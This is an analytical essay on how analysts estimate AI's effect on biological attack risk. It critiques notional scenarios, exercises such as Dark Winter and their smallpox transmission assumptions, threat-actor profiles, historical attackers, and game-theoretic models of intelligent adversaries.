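Incident data give cyber analysts a chance to find out that they were wrong. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses, measured consistently, hardly change, the analysts have good reason to review their estimates. This wouldn't be a clean test, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly and it is hard to attribute a trend to one level of AI ability. For biological attacks, analysts have no yearly series to compare their estimates with.

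### When the outbreak is given

Tabletop exercises can look like a way to get the missing data, because real people take part and organisers can repeat them. The research organisation RAND ran ten such exercises with 119 participants, including senior US officials, analysts and subject specialists. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic while several states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response.

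The organisers decided in advance that AI could generate the virus and that the virus would escape. The ten sessions therefore provide ten observations of how officials and experts respond. They do not show how likely the pandemic is, much less how likely a deliberate attack is, since the release in the scenario was an accident. Rich Girven, one of the organisers, has described the series' goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

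The exercises were useful as a study of responses. Participants' recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. Other researchers can investigate these questions. Participants also ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need. That may well be right, but they had just spent the session dealing with a pandemic, and a scenario about a foiled plot might have led them to put intelligence work first.

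### Measurable indicators and stated assumptions

Some specialists would like to rely less on invented cases. In February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, brought together about 25 experts in Paris. According to *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), participants recommended moving from broad scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. They favoured "if–then" rules, under which a stated result triggers a response agreed in advance, even when nobody can calculate the full risk. They also called for safe proxy environments for testing AI tools.

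The advantage of an indicator is that people can check whether a model has reached it. A hospital might decide to order more generator fuel when it has less than 24 hours' supply, and anyone can read the gauge. But the choice of 24 hours depends on a scenario about how long an outage might last and how quickly a lorry could arrive. Similarly, a score on a biology test means little for safety without an account of who might use the ability and what else they would need. The participants don't seem to have wanted to give up scenarios altogether. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, a web summary of the same workshop, lists strategic scenario planning among eight proposed actions.

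The best argument for notional scenarios is that officials have to make decisions about AI anyway, and will otherwise rely on assumptions about an attack that they haven't written down. Oreskes and colleagues compare a model to a novel, which can be convincing even though parts of it are invented, and suggest asking how much comes from observation, how much from informed judgement and how much from convenience. A reader can ask this about each input to Walsh's calculation, but not about an official's unexplained feeling that chatbots are dangerous or harmless.

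Murray and colleagues tested whether a critic would notice a bad assumption. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates with the reasons for each, but had falsified three of the estimates and their reasons. The expert objected to all three. The experiment involved only one expert, and it tested the review process rather than the accuracy of the other nine estimates. A cybersecurity expert can also draw on many real intrusions when a number looks wrong. A biosecurity expert reviewing a notional attack could still catch a contradiction or an implausible claim about laboratory work, but would have few real cases to use in challenging the estimated overall chance of success.

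## Which scenarios are written and which are left out

A reviewer can question every number in a notional attack and still miss that the analyst left out a more important attack. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as a list of scenarios, and a single pair of scenarios covers only one entry in that list. The other entries matter because a chatbot may help some attackers a great deal and others hardly at all.

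### One term of a sum

Anterola and colleagues calculate the effect of AI on misuse by adding up pathways, or types of attack:

$$\Delta E[H_{AI}] = \sum_j \left( E[H_{j,AI}] - E[H_{j,baseline}] \right)$$

The term for pathway $j$ is its expected yearly harm with AI minus its expected yearly harm without AI. An analyst who writes one pair of scenarios has at best estimated one of these terms.

Suppose that only two kinds of attack are possible, and that AI triples the expected deaths from the smaller one but makes no difference to the larger one.

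| Invented scenario | Expected deaths a year without AI | Expected deaths a year with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 0.2 | 0.6 | Tripled |
| Well-funded expert group | 20 | 20 | None |
| Total | 20.2 | 20.6 | Up 2% |

An analyst who wrote only the novice scenario would report that AI triples the risk, while one who wrote only the other scenario would report no effect. The second answer is much closer to AI's actual effect on total risk, but neither analyst could know this from their own scenario.

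Using one scenario to estimate the change in total risk can even give the wrong direction. Suppose AI also helps health agencies spot outbreaks sooner, which cuts the expected deaths from the expert group's attack by 5%, to 19. The total is then 19.6, 3% lower than without AI, although expected deaths in the novice scenario still triple. An analyst can use one scenario to estimate the change in the total only if AI changes the other risks by a similar factor, and has to examine those risks to find out.

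Kaplan and Garrick anticipated the complaint that no list of scenarios is complete, and suggested adding a category for everything the analyst hadn't thought of. Adding it is honest, but somebody still has to give the category a probability and a consequence.

Anterola and colleagues faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. They estimated that AI adds about $68 billion a year in harm, 73% of it from common attacks such as phishing, and they left out any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm from common attacks, the estimate would fall to about $31 billion.

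### Choosing from 560 combinations

Murray and colleagues begin their six-step method by choosing scenarios. Second, they break each scenario into quantities that a specialist can estimate: the number of actors, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. Third, they estimate these quantities for actors who have no help from AI. Fourth, they choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly benchmark scores. Fifth, specialists judge how each quantity would change if a model could reach a given score. Finally, they use a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates into a yearly risk.

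Only scenarios selected in the first step go through the other five. For cyberattacks, the team built scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a means of attack, which they call a vector. The actors range from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the targets include health care, finance and defence. There are 560 possible combinations. The team mostly kept kinds of attack that were common in past incidents and dropped implausible pairings, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military target. They also favoured scenarios in which language models would give attackers new skills, let them attack more often or make a new kind of attack possible.

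That last preference makes sense for deciding where to put safeguards, but it would bias an estimate of AI's average effect upwards, as would happen in a drug trial if doctors enrolled only the patients they expected to respond. The preference for familiar attacks may bias the total downwards, because it leaves out attacks that nobody could carry out before. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards familiar attacks, and argue that new kinds would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. They wrote in late 2025, so an analyst using the method now would have to make that judgement again.

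One reason so few scenarios are modelled is that a single one can take specialists up to a month of part-time work. At that pace, a panel would need more than 46 years to model all 560. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate total risk, but found that credible estimates required so much detail that they had to cover fewer scenarios. Their calculations could have included a "leak" term, an allowance for routes to success that nobody modelled. They set it to zero for simplicity, and say they don't claim to have included every route.

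### The grid for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues filled in the same grid for biology. They list five combinations, with actors ranging from a novice to a state programme. The less skilled actors use a known agent, while the expert teams and states use an altered or new one.

All five scenarios target a civilian population. Anterola and colleagues explain that they held the target constant because biorisk scenarios usually involve mass-casualty events. This is a reasonable way to keep the grid manageable, but it means that earlier scenario writers' habits determined part of the new list. The grid has no row for attacks on livestock, crops, soldiers, or one particular person. Murray and colleagues could consult incident records to see whether they had left out something common, but there have been too few biological attacks for such a check to be much use.

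The list of scenarios would change if the dimensions did. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) builds its threat scenarios from the environment in which people use a model, the source of the threat and the model capability that enables it, but not from the target. For biological and chemical risks, test scores alone did not show which attacks the models made more dangerous. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested needed stronger safeguards, and it wrote that any further claim would require detailed threat modelling.

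### The pull towards mass casualties

The threshold for catastrophe in California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, is much lower than the harm in most biorisk scenarios. According to Anterola and colleagues, the law covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in property damage. Company scenarios often involve pandemics, and Anthropic's upper biological threshold concerns weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, which killed millions.

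An attack that killed 200 people would therefore be a catastrophe under the law but far smaller than the scenarios that companies use. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold designed around mass casualties would be triggered too late by the law's standard. They chose that scale because the companies' thresholds are written for it, and they present their approach as a complement to the law. A grid with only civilian targets, and with harm measured in casualties, would also leave out a deliberate outbreak of animal disease, which might kill nobody and still cost more than a billion dollars.

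If pandemics make up most of the expected harm, an analyst with time for only a few scenarios should probably write about pandemics. Even an unlikely pandemic can matter more than several small attacks, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths comes to 100 expected deaths, as many as ten certain attacks that kill ten people each. However, the attacks that have happened were small (the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people), and AI might make small attacks more likely well before it made a pandemic more likely. An analyst who had written only pandemic scenarios would miss that change.

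### Why detail makes a story convincing

A scenario writer also has to decide how much detail to include. Every added detail can only lower the probability of the story, or at best leave it unchanged, because the detail might turn out differently:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a smallpox attack on an American city in the next ten years. If one in five such attacks would come during a military crisis abroad, the chance of an attack during a crisis is 0.2%. If one in twenty of those would begin in Oklahoma City, the chance of an attack that matches every detail is 0.01%, a hundredth of the original figure.

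People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one it contains. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The typical answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper.

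The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, and an outcome with a cause is easier to imagine than the outcome alone. A biological attack scenario provides causes at every step, including an actor with a grievance, a source of money and a plan that works.

Detail can legitimately change a reader's estimate of how likely an attack is. A reader who thought an attack was impossible may learn of a general route they had overlooked, and should then raise their estimate for the whole family of attacks. But they shouldn't give the specific story a higher probability than the family it belongs to. An analyst can guard against this error by asking specialists to judge a one-line description before they read the full story.

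### Dark Winter

Dark Winter, the best-known American bioterrorism scenario, shows how much can depend on one assumption. On June 22 and 23, 2001, former senior officials acted out three meetings of the US National Security Council during an imaginary smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The Center for Health Security, the successor to one of the groups that ran the exercise, says on its page *Dark Winter* that the disease reached 25 states and 15 other countries in 13 imaginary days. By then there were about 16,000 reported cases and 1,000 deaths, and vaccine was running out, according to *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Scientific American gave the projected toll as three million people infected and one million dead.

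The script, published as the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), is full of details that make the story convincing. It opens with Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border, a named al-Qaeda operative under arrest in Russia and high heating-oil prices in a severe winter. The players also watched five video news clips. None of this affects how smallpox spreads, but it helped the players take the exercise seriously. That is useful in training but a drawback for anyone judging how likely the attack is.

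### How many people does each patient infect?

The projected toll depended heavily on the transmission rate, the average number of people each patient infects. The designers used 10, although they told the players that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others. The historical rates would have produced a higher toll.

Later estimates of how many people each smallpox patient infects vary with the outbreaks counted. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945 and counted how many people the first patients infected. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* reported an estimate that researchers had made with a mathematical model. The organisers lowered their figure for Atlantic Storm, a second smallpox exercise in 2005, according to an excerpt from the Center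 for Health Security (2022).

| Source | People infected by each patient |
|---|---|
| Dark Winter, briefing to players | 13 to 20 |
| Dark Winter, projections | 10 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues, all 51 outbreaks | 2 (median) |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues, first patient not diagnosed | 5 (median) |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues, mainly hospital outbreaks | 12 (median) |
| Model estimate reported by CIDRAP | 4 to 6, sometimes 10 to 12 in hospitals or crowded, poor populations |
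| Atlantic Storm | 3, then 0.25 with vaccination and other controls |

The median of 2 is probably too low for a covert attack today. Most people in those post-war populations had been vaccinated as children, and doctors often recognised the first patient and acted quickly. After a covert attack, doctors might not recognise the first patient, so the outbreaks in which that patient went undiagnosed are a better comparison. Their median of 5 falls within the range that CIDRAP reported. The researchers who estimated that range thought that estimates of around 2 had neglected existing immunity, and that estimates of 10 to 20 came from unusual outbreaks.

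A rate of 10 new cases per patient is possible in bad conditions, but it is about twice what the evidence suggests for a typical outbreak. This difference matters because it compounds. If the rate stayed constant for three rounds of infection, each original patient would lead to 1,000 new cases in the third round at a rate of 10, compared with 125 at a rate of 5 and 8 at a rate of 2.

The designers' choice of historical evidence helps to explain the high figure. According to *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006), they based their epidemiological assumptions largely on one outbreak, in Yugoslavia in 1972. That outbreak was extreme in at least one respect, the number of people vaccinated for each case of disease. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* gives an average of 14,411 across 14 outbreaks, which drops to 6,370 without Yugoslavia. This ratio measures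 the response rather than the spread of the virus.

### The critics and the organisers

Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist who wrote a critique for the US Army War College, objected that a rate of 10 was about three times the historical average. He argued that with so high a rate, the players could do almost nothing to contain the outbreak, and disaster would follow whatever they decided. This is a serious objection to an exercise about decisions, because the players couldn't learn which choices help.

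Leitenberg also criticised what the designers assumed about attackers. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *America's bioterror bugaboo* recounts that he called the premise of Atlantic Storm absurd because an al-Qaeda splinter group would not have had the necessary abilities. In Dark Winter, the players were told in a single line of a slide that attackers who had the virus would face no major technical problems. An analyst studying uplift would need to examine that claim, because AI cannot add to the attackers' abilities in a scenario where they can already do everything.

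The organisers defend the high rate by saying that a patient could infect 10 to 20 others in European outbreaks before smallpox was eradicated. They add that smallpox has never broken out in a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's. *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss and colleagues, 2004) similarly argued that policymakers had not given enough thought to a competently executed attack. Low immunity today is a good reason to go above the median of 2, but a weaker reason to go all the way to 10, because the estimate of 4 to 6 already tries to account for immunity.

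The organisers of Dark Winter call the scenario fictional, including the modelling inputs, and describe it as a teaching resource. Lakoff's *Unprepared* likewise presents the exercise as a way to teach officials about an event whose likelihood was hard or impossible to assess. That purpose answers the complaint that Dark Winter was a bad forecast. But officials and journalists can treat a teaching scenario as evidence outside the exercise, and Scientific American reported that a US plan to vaccinate 10.5 million people was based partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, told the Los Angeles Times that Dark Winter had driven "disastrous policies" on biodefence.

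### When one demanding scenario is enough

The best reply to these criticisms came from Nunn, who told a congressional hearing a month after the exercise that the attack was only a test, but "our lack of preparation is a real emergency." One plausible attack that would exhaust a vaccine stockpile is enough to show that the stockpile is too small, even if nobody has added up every other scenario. Similarly, an engineer who finds one realistic load that would break a bridge doesn't need to study other loads before strengthening it.

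The argument still depends on what counts as plausible. Dark Winter's script put the US stockpile at 12 million doses. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* gives an example in which 100 initial infections lead to 4,200 cases and require about 9 million doses. Because the number of doses per case varies widely, having enough for 95% of the modelled possibilities would take about 29 million. With a transmission rate of 2, the outbreak reaches 1,548 cases even though control measures start 15 days later, and meeting the same 95% threshold takes about 11 million doses. The stockpile would have been large enough for that attack, but perhaps not for one that infected thousands of people at the start.

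A planner who can't settle the transmission rate might sensibly buy the extra vaccine anyway, because unused doses cost money but make nobody ill. Vaccinating people in advance, however, can harm them. Dark Winter's script gave a historical rate of 1 serious reaction in 300,000 and a possible current rate as high as 1 in 5,000. For the 10.5 million people in the US plan, that would mean between 35 and 2,100 serious reactions, whether or not an attack ever came. To justify that harm, officials would need some idea of how likely an attack was, which Dark Winter could not provide.

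One demanding scenario of AI misuse may be reason enough for a company to run another safety test before it releases a model. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a model that medical researchers would use every day, because the loss to those researchers is certain and the scenario does not show how likely such an attack is.

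## Imagined attackers and observed ones

The likelihood of an attack depends partly on who might attempt it, and scenario writers usually have to invent that person too. Their choice can change the result a great deal. Walsh's calculation, for example, would give a very different result if students stood in for the attacker instead of biologists with doctorates.

### What an actor profile contains

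In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang proposed describing every threat actor by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The tiers draw on research into terrorism, cybersecurity and biological weapons.

| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill with AI systems | Types prompts into an ordinary chatbot | Makes AI do things that experts thought impossible |
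| Prior domain knowledge | Biology the actor knows without AI | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | The group around the actor | One person, or up to four who share all the work | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already at hand | Whatever the public can get | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
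| Time horizon | Time spent, including preparation | Under a day | Six months or more |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, so there are $5^5 \times 4 = 12{,}500$ possible profiles. A writer who says only that the attacker knows no biology fixes one attribute and leaves 2,500 profiles open.

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and spends one to six months on the plan. A chatbot that explains biology would add little to what this person already knows. Zhang therefore suggests that evaluators worried about such an attacker should test whether AI helps with planning and recruit trained biologists rather than undergraduates.

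Filling in a profile takes judgement even when the tiers are defined. Zhang writes that the student has little experience of AI beyond ordinary chat interfaces. That matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang places the student in the second tier, which is for people who run their own models.

Zhang limited the taxonomy to capacities, so its six attributes leave out aims. A scenario also needs to specify the attacker's aims. A microbiologist who wants to kill millions could have the same profile as one who wants to make a single rival ill, but they would plan different attacks and stop at different points.

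The attacker's attributes also have to fit the attack. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, part of a 2008 review, considers an invented outdoor attack far larger than the anthrax letters of 2001. The reviewers reasoned that one deranged person or a small cell was unlikely to have carried out an attack of that size, and that a well-funded group, perhaps with a state behind it, was more likely. A writer who wants both a lone novice and a huge death toll has to explain how a novice could kill so many people. Help from AI is a possible explanation, but the analysis is supposed to find out whether AI could provide that help.

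### What company policies say about the attacker

Zhang also collected every description of a threat actor from the published safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood on April 21, 2026. The table below covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the policies usually treat together.

| Company | Who the attacker is |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject |
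| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, alone or in small teams; for novel weapons, expert-backed teams with at least moderate resources |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology; elsewhere, a "determined" actor |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert, or an expert |
| Meta | People of low or moderate skill, including small cells; also well-resourced groups of highly skilled people |
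| Microsoft | People of medium skill, such as those with a scientific or technical education; also experts educated to doctoral level |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; also experts, terrorists and other non-state actors |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and apparently xAI | No description |

Four of the twelve apparently don't describe the attacker at all. The other eight mostly describe skill or resources in a few words. None of the passages Zhang collected gives a sum of money or a length of time for an attack with these weapons. Developers can be more specific, as Magic is about cyberattacks. It describes someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing.

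The descriptions of beginners don't match either. A third-year biology student could count as a novice in OpenAI's sense but has much more than the introductory experience G42 describes. Two companies could therefore test quite different people and both report that a model gives beginners little help. Zhang proposes that developers fill in all six attributes before they run a test, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. This would stop a company from waiting until it has seen the results to decide who its test represented. It would not make the chosen attacker realistic, and for that an analyst has to study people who have carried out attacks.

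### The lone novice and the historical cases

Much of the public worry concerns a lone novice who wants to kill as many people as possible and keeps trying. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". The argument is that few people have both the desire and the ability to cause mass death, and that AI could give the ability to people who have only the desire.

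None of the three best-known biological attackers was like this. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Several members took part, and a nurse who ran the commune's medical services led the biological work. They wanted to keep other residents from voting in a county election so that the commune's candidates would win. Nobody died, and the election plan failed.

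Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and a leader who prophesied an apocalyptic war. The cult tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents and is not known to have killed anyone that way. *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (Clarke, 1999), written by a White House official, mentions a failed attempt against Americans in Japan. The cult's 1993 anthrax attempt had already failed at the acquisition step, because the material it obtained could not cause serious disease.

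Aum became famous for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which used the chemical nerve agent sarin. Zhang estimates that the sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 prices. The attack killed 13 people according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and 14 according to Transformer. Many more people could have died if the cult had planned the release better.

Several specialists told The Irish Times that Aum is the kind of group they worry AI could help. Aum is a reasonable example, since it wanted mass death and failed for lack of skill. But it was also rich, organised and patient, and it still failed at acquisition. A novice with a chatbot would have to make up for a lack of money, colleagues and equipment as well as knowledge.

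The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that a US Army anthrax specialist had prepared and posted them alone, and investigators suggested that the motive was to revive support for a vaccine programme. The specialist died in 2008, before a court could examine either claim, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. Some of the letters told the reader to take an antibiotic, which suggests that the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. If the FBI was right, one person completed every step, but that person had expert knowledge and access to a government laboratory.

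Other cases do involve lone amateurs. In 2013, two Americans with no scientific career separately mailed letters containing ricin, a toxin, to President Obama and other officials. Nobody died. Both senders match the imagined novice in skill, but they targeted particular people and did not attempt mass murder.

The absence of novices from the known cases counts less against the novice scenario than it might seem to, for two reasons. First, the known cases are only those that somebody detected. Health officials blamed the Oregon outbreak on poor hygiene among food handlers until the commune's leader accused former aides a year later, and a novice who gave up at the first step would probably leave no trace. Second, the worry about AI is that it would let people attack who previously couldn't, so we would expect those people to be missing from cases that predate AI whether or not the worry is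 justified.

Better evidence comes from people who already have the skill. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, so lack of ability cannot be what stops most of these people. This evidence applies imperfectly to everyone else, because people who spend years earning a doctorate probably have more to lose than the average violent loner, and their colleagues might notice a change in them. Still, it suggests that if many more people gained the ability, the number of new attackers would be far smaller than the number of newly able people.

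Scenarios also assume that the attacker will persist. Zhang cites a study of American terrorism in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable information on timing. Half of these took 95 days or fewer to plan, and a quarter took more than 285 days, so between a quarter and a half fell in the top tier of six months or more. Money was also usually short, with nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 costing less than $50,000 in today's prices. Most terrorists use simpler weapons, and anyone set on a biological one might well plan for longer. But a writer whose scenario has a novice working steadily for a year ought to state that such a person is fairly unusual.

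People who want to kill can also choose weapons that aren't biological. According to The Irish Times, University of Cambridge researchers reported in July 2026 that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had used several chatbots for combat operations and to design explosive devices. The group wanted to kill, was persistent and had AI tools, and the researchers observed it working on conventional weapons.

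### Working scientists in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company believes no other private company has published such evidence. Unlike the lone novice, the people in these cases are all working scientists.

One case began with a grant application for research at a military institute to give a mosquito-borne virus new or stronger properties. In another, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on bird flu. A third user had Claude draft an entire grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the researchers in both gave largely medical reasons for the work.

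On Zhang's scale, these users would rank high on knowledge and infrastructure, so AI could help them mainly by saving time. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher, who was using some of its weakest models, got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Claude did more for the pox virus application, writing everything from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. But a well-written grant application is far from a weapon, and scientists routinely write such applications for ordinary research.

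Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The same experiments can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, and the researchers may not know which one they are working for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. A profile of such a scientist would need to list the scientist's aims separately from those of whoever runs the programme.

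Anthropic's decision to ban the accounts doesn't establish the users' purpose either. In the venom and toxin cases, the company says it banned them because the users were in places where it does not offer Claude. Anthropic wrote that evaluations of AI models "provide evidence of capability" but cannot show that anyone would use that capability for weapons, and it presented the five cases as a different kind of evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported the statement as being about the cases themselves.

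Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity tied to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. The figure is not a count of weapons projects. It also can't be generalized to all Claude users, because Anthropic looked at institutions it already considered a concern.

The evidence is also limited to people Anthropic detected, and the company chose the cases in its report because they were notable or new. The evidence can't show how many people did similar work undetected, or what people do with other companies' models or models they run on their own computers.

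The selection also makes it hard to compare scientists with novices. Anthropic writes that openly malicious requests tend to come from less sophisticated people, that its safeguards would probably stop them, and that it set out to report more ambiguous cases. The report would therefore look roughly as it does, with five scientists and no novices, even if many novices had tried and been refused.

The cases do establish that trained people in state-backed laboratories want to use these models for research that could be misused. Anthropic draws a similarly limited conclusion and says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases give scenario writers a good reason to include an expert in a well-equipped laboratory who uses AI to work faster, as well as a novice who can't do anything without it.

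### Attackers who choose

The attacker in a notional scenario follows the writer's plan, however detailed the profile. Real attackers can study the defences, compare their options and change their minds. In 2008, a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council raised this difference as a central objection to a bioterrorism risk assessment that DHS had completed in 2006.

DHS had ranked 28 biological agents with an event tree, a branching diagram in which each path from start to finish is one scenario. Specialists estimated the probability of every branch, including those where attackers choose a target or an agent, and a computer multiplied the probabilities along each path. Engineers developed this method for nuclear reactors and similar systems, and it suits them because a valve does not choose when to fail. The National Academies committee argued that when the opponent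 is intelligent, the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

A burglary makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that 70% of burglars try the front door of a house and 30% try the back, and that half of them get in either way. The owner then fits a better lock on the front door, which cuts the chance of success there to 10%. With fixed probabilities, the overall chance of a successful burglary falls from 50% to 22%:

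$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.22$$

But if every burglar can see the new lock, they will all go round to the back, and the chance stays at 50%. The analyst's prediction about the lock would then be wrong, even though the figures behind it were accurate when collected.

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) offers three kinds of model in which the attacker's choice comes out of the calculation. In one of them, the defender chooses defences $d$, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack $a$, and the defender responds with measures $m$:

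$$\min_d \; \max_a \; \min_m \; \left( \text{damage}_{d,a} - \text{mitigation}_{d,a,m} \right)$$

The attacker wants to maximise the total harm that the defender is trying to minimise. To judge a new defence, an analyst works out which attack would do the most harm once the defence is in place, allowing for the response. The committee acknowledged that perhaps none of the three models was adequate alone.

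In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and three other members of the committee (2008) illustrated the objection with the attacks of September 11, 2001. They wrote that experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing planes. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, so the risk would have looked insignificant.

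This argument is weaker than the one about the lock, because an analyst who adds up all the possible targets and weapons can still find a large total risk. Fixed probabilities cause the largest errors when someone uses them to predict the effect of a new defence, because the defence changes what attackers choose.

### The replies from DHS

DHS (2008) answered a draft of the review at length, first arguing that the probabilities already accounted for attackers being intelligent. The analysts who supplied the probabilities came from the intelligence agencies, and had first discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. One member of the committee had agreed at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this.

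That seems partly right. Someone who has watched burglars for years might well know that 70% prefer the front door, and why. But that figure depends on the locks in place at the time, so the analysts would have to give new probabilities every time DHS considered a new defence. The reply therefore works better for ranking today's risks than for deciding what to buy next.

DHS also objected that the committee's models assume too clever an attacker. To choose the most harmful attack, a terrorist would have to predict how much harm each option would do, and DHS pointed out that the US government could not always do this even after a decade of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and nobody has good data on those. Aum's failure with anthrax supports this objection.

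The committee's partial answer was that a defender who prepares for the deadliest choice will do better than the model predicts if attackers choose badly or have some goal other than causing the most deaths. That makes the model a safe basis for planning but, like any worst case, a poor estimate of how much harm to expect. In the burglary example, if only half the burglars notice the new lock, the chance of a break-in is 36%, between the 22% of the fixed model, where none notice, and the 50% of the model where all do.

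Specialists have continued to disagree about using fixed probabilities for terrorists' decisions. DHS asked two risk analysts to review the literature and poll leading experts, and reported that the practice was at worst scientifically debatable. Brown and Cox (2011) argued against it in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, saying that attackers research their options before choosing, so the probabilities they act on can differ from the defender's even when the defender's experts are well trained and unbiased.

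Their point matters more now that a chatbot can help with the research. In Walsh's paired scenarios, both attackers follow the same five steps, so AI can only make those steps easier. An attacker free to choose might use AI to find a route that suits its strengths, and the paired scenarios would then understate AI's effect. The attacker might equally learn from AI that the plan is likely to fail, and give up or turn to explosives, which would lower the biological risk but perhaps raise another. In either case, AI would weaken DHS's objection somewhat, because attackers with better advice would be closer to the well-informed opponent in the committee's models.

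Red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win, is a cheaper way to let the attacker choose. The National Academies committee recommended using it to test the scenarios that DHS's method favoured, since the players may think of something the analysts overlooked. It would be easy to add to a notional scenario, with the writer supplying the profile and the players deciding what someone with that profile would do. Red teaming reveals options and weak points, but the committee warned that it doesn't directly show officials which defences are worth the money. The players are also still officials or specialists imagining what an attacker wants.

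More elaborate methods have the same difficulty. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that drops the usual assumption of common knowledge, that each side knows what the other knows. This is more realistic, but the defender must still estimate what the attacker believes and wants.

### How many such people exist

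If the other inputs are sound, an analyst can use an actor profile to estimate how much AI would help a person with given knowledge, equipment and time. The number of people who fit the profile and want to attack has to come from other sources, such as criminal cases, intelligence or research on violent groups. Similarly, a crash test with a dummy of a given height and weight can show how well a car protects someone of that size, but not how many people of that size drive or how often they crash.

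Zhang checked the taxonomy by confirming that at least one plausible type of actor belongs in every tier. This is a sensible test of whether the tiers are useful, but it requires no evidence that anyone in them is planning an attack. A profile can specify a budget to the dollar without describing any real actor.

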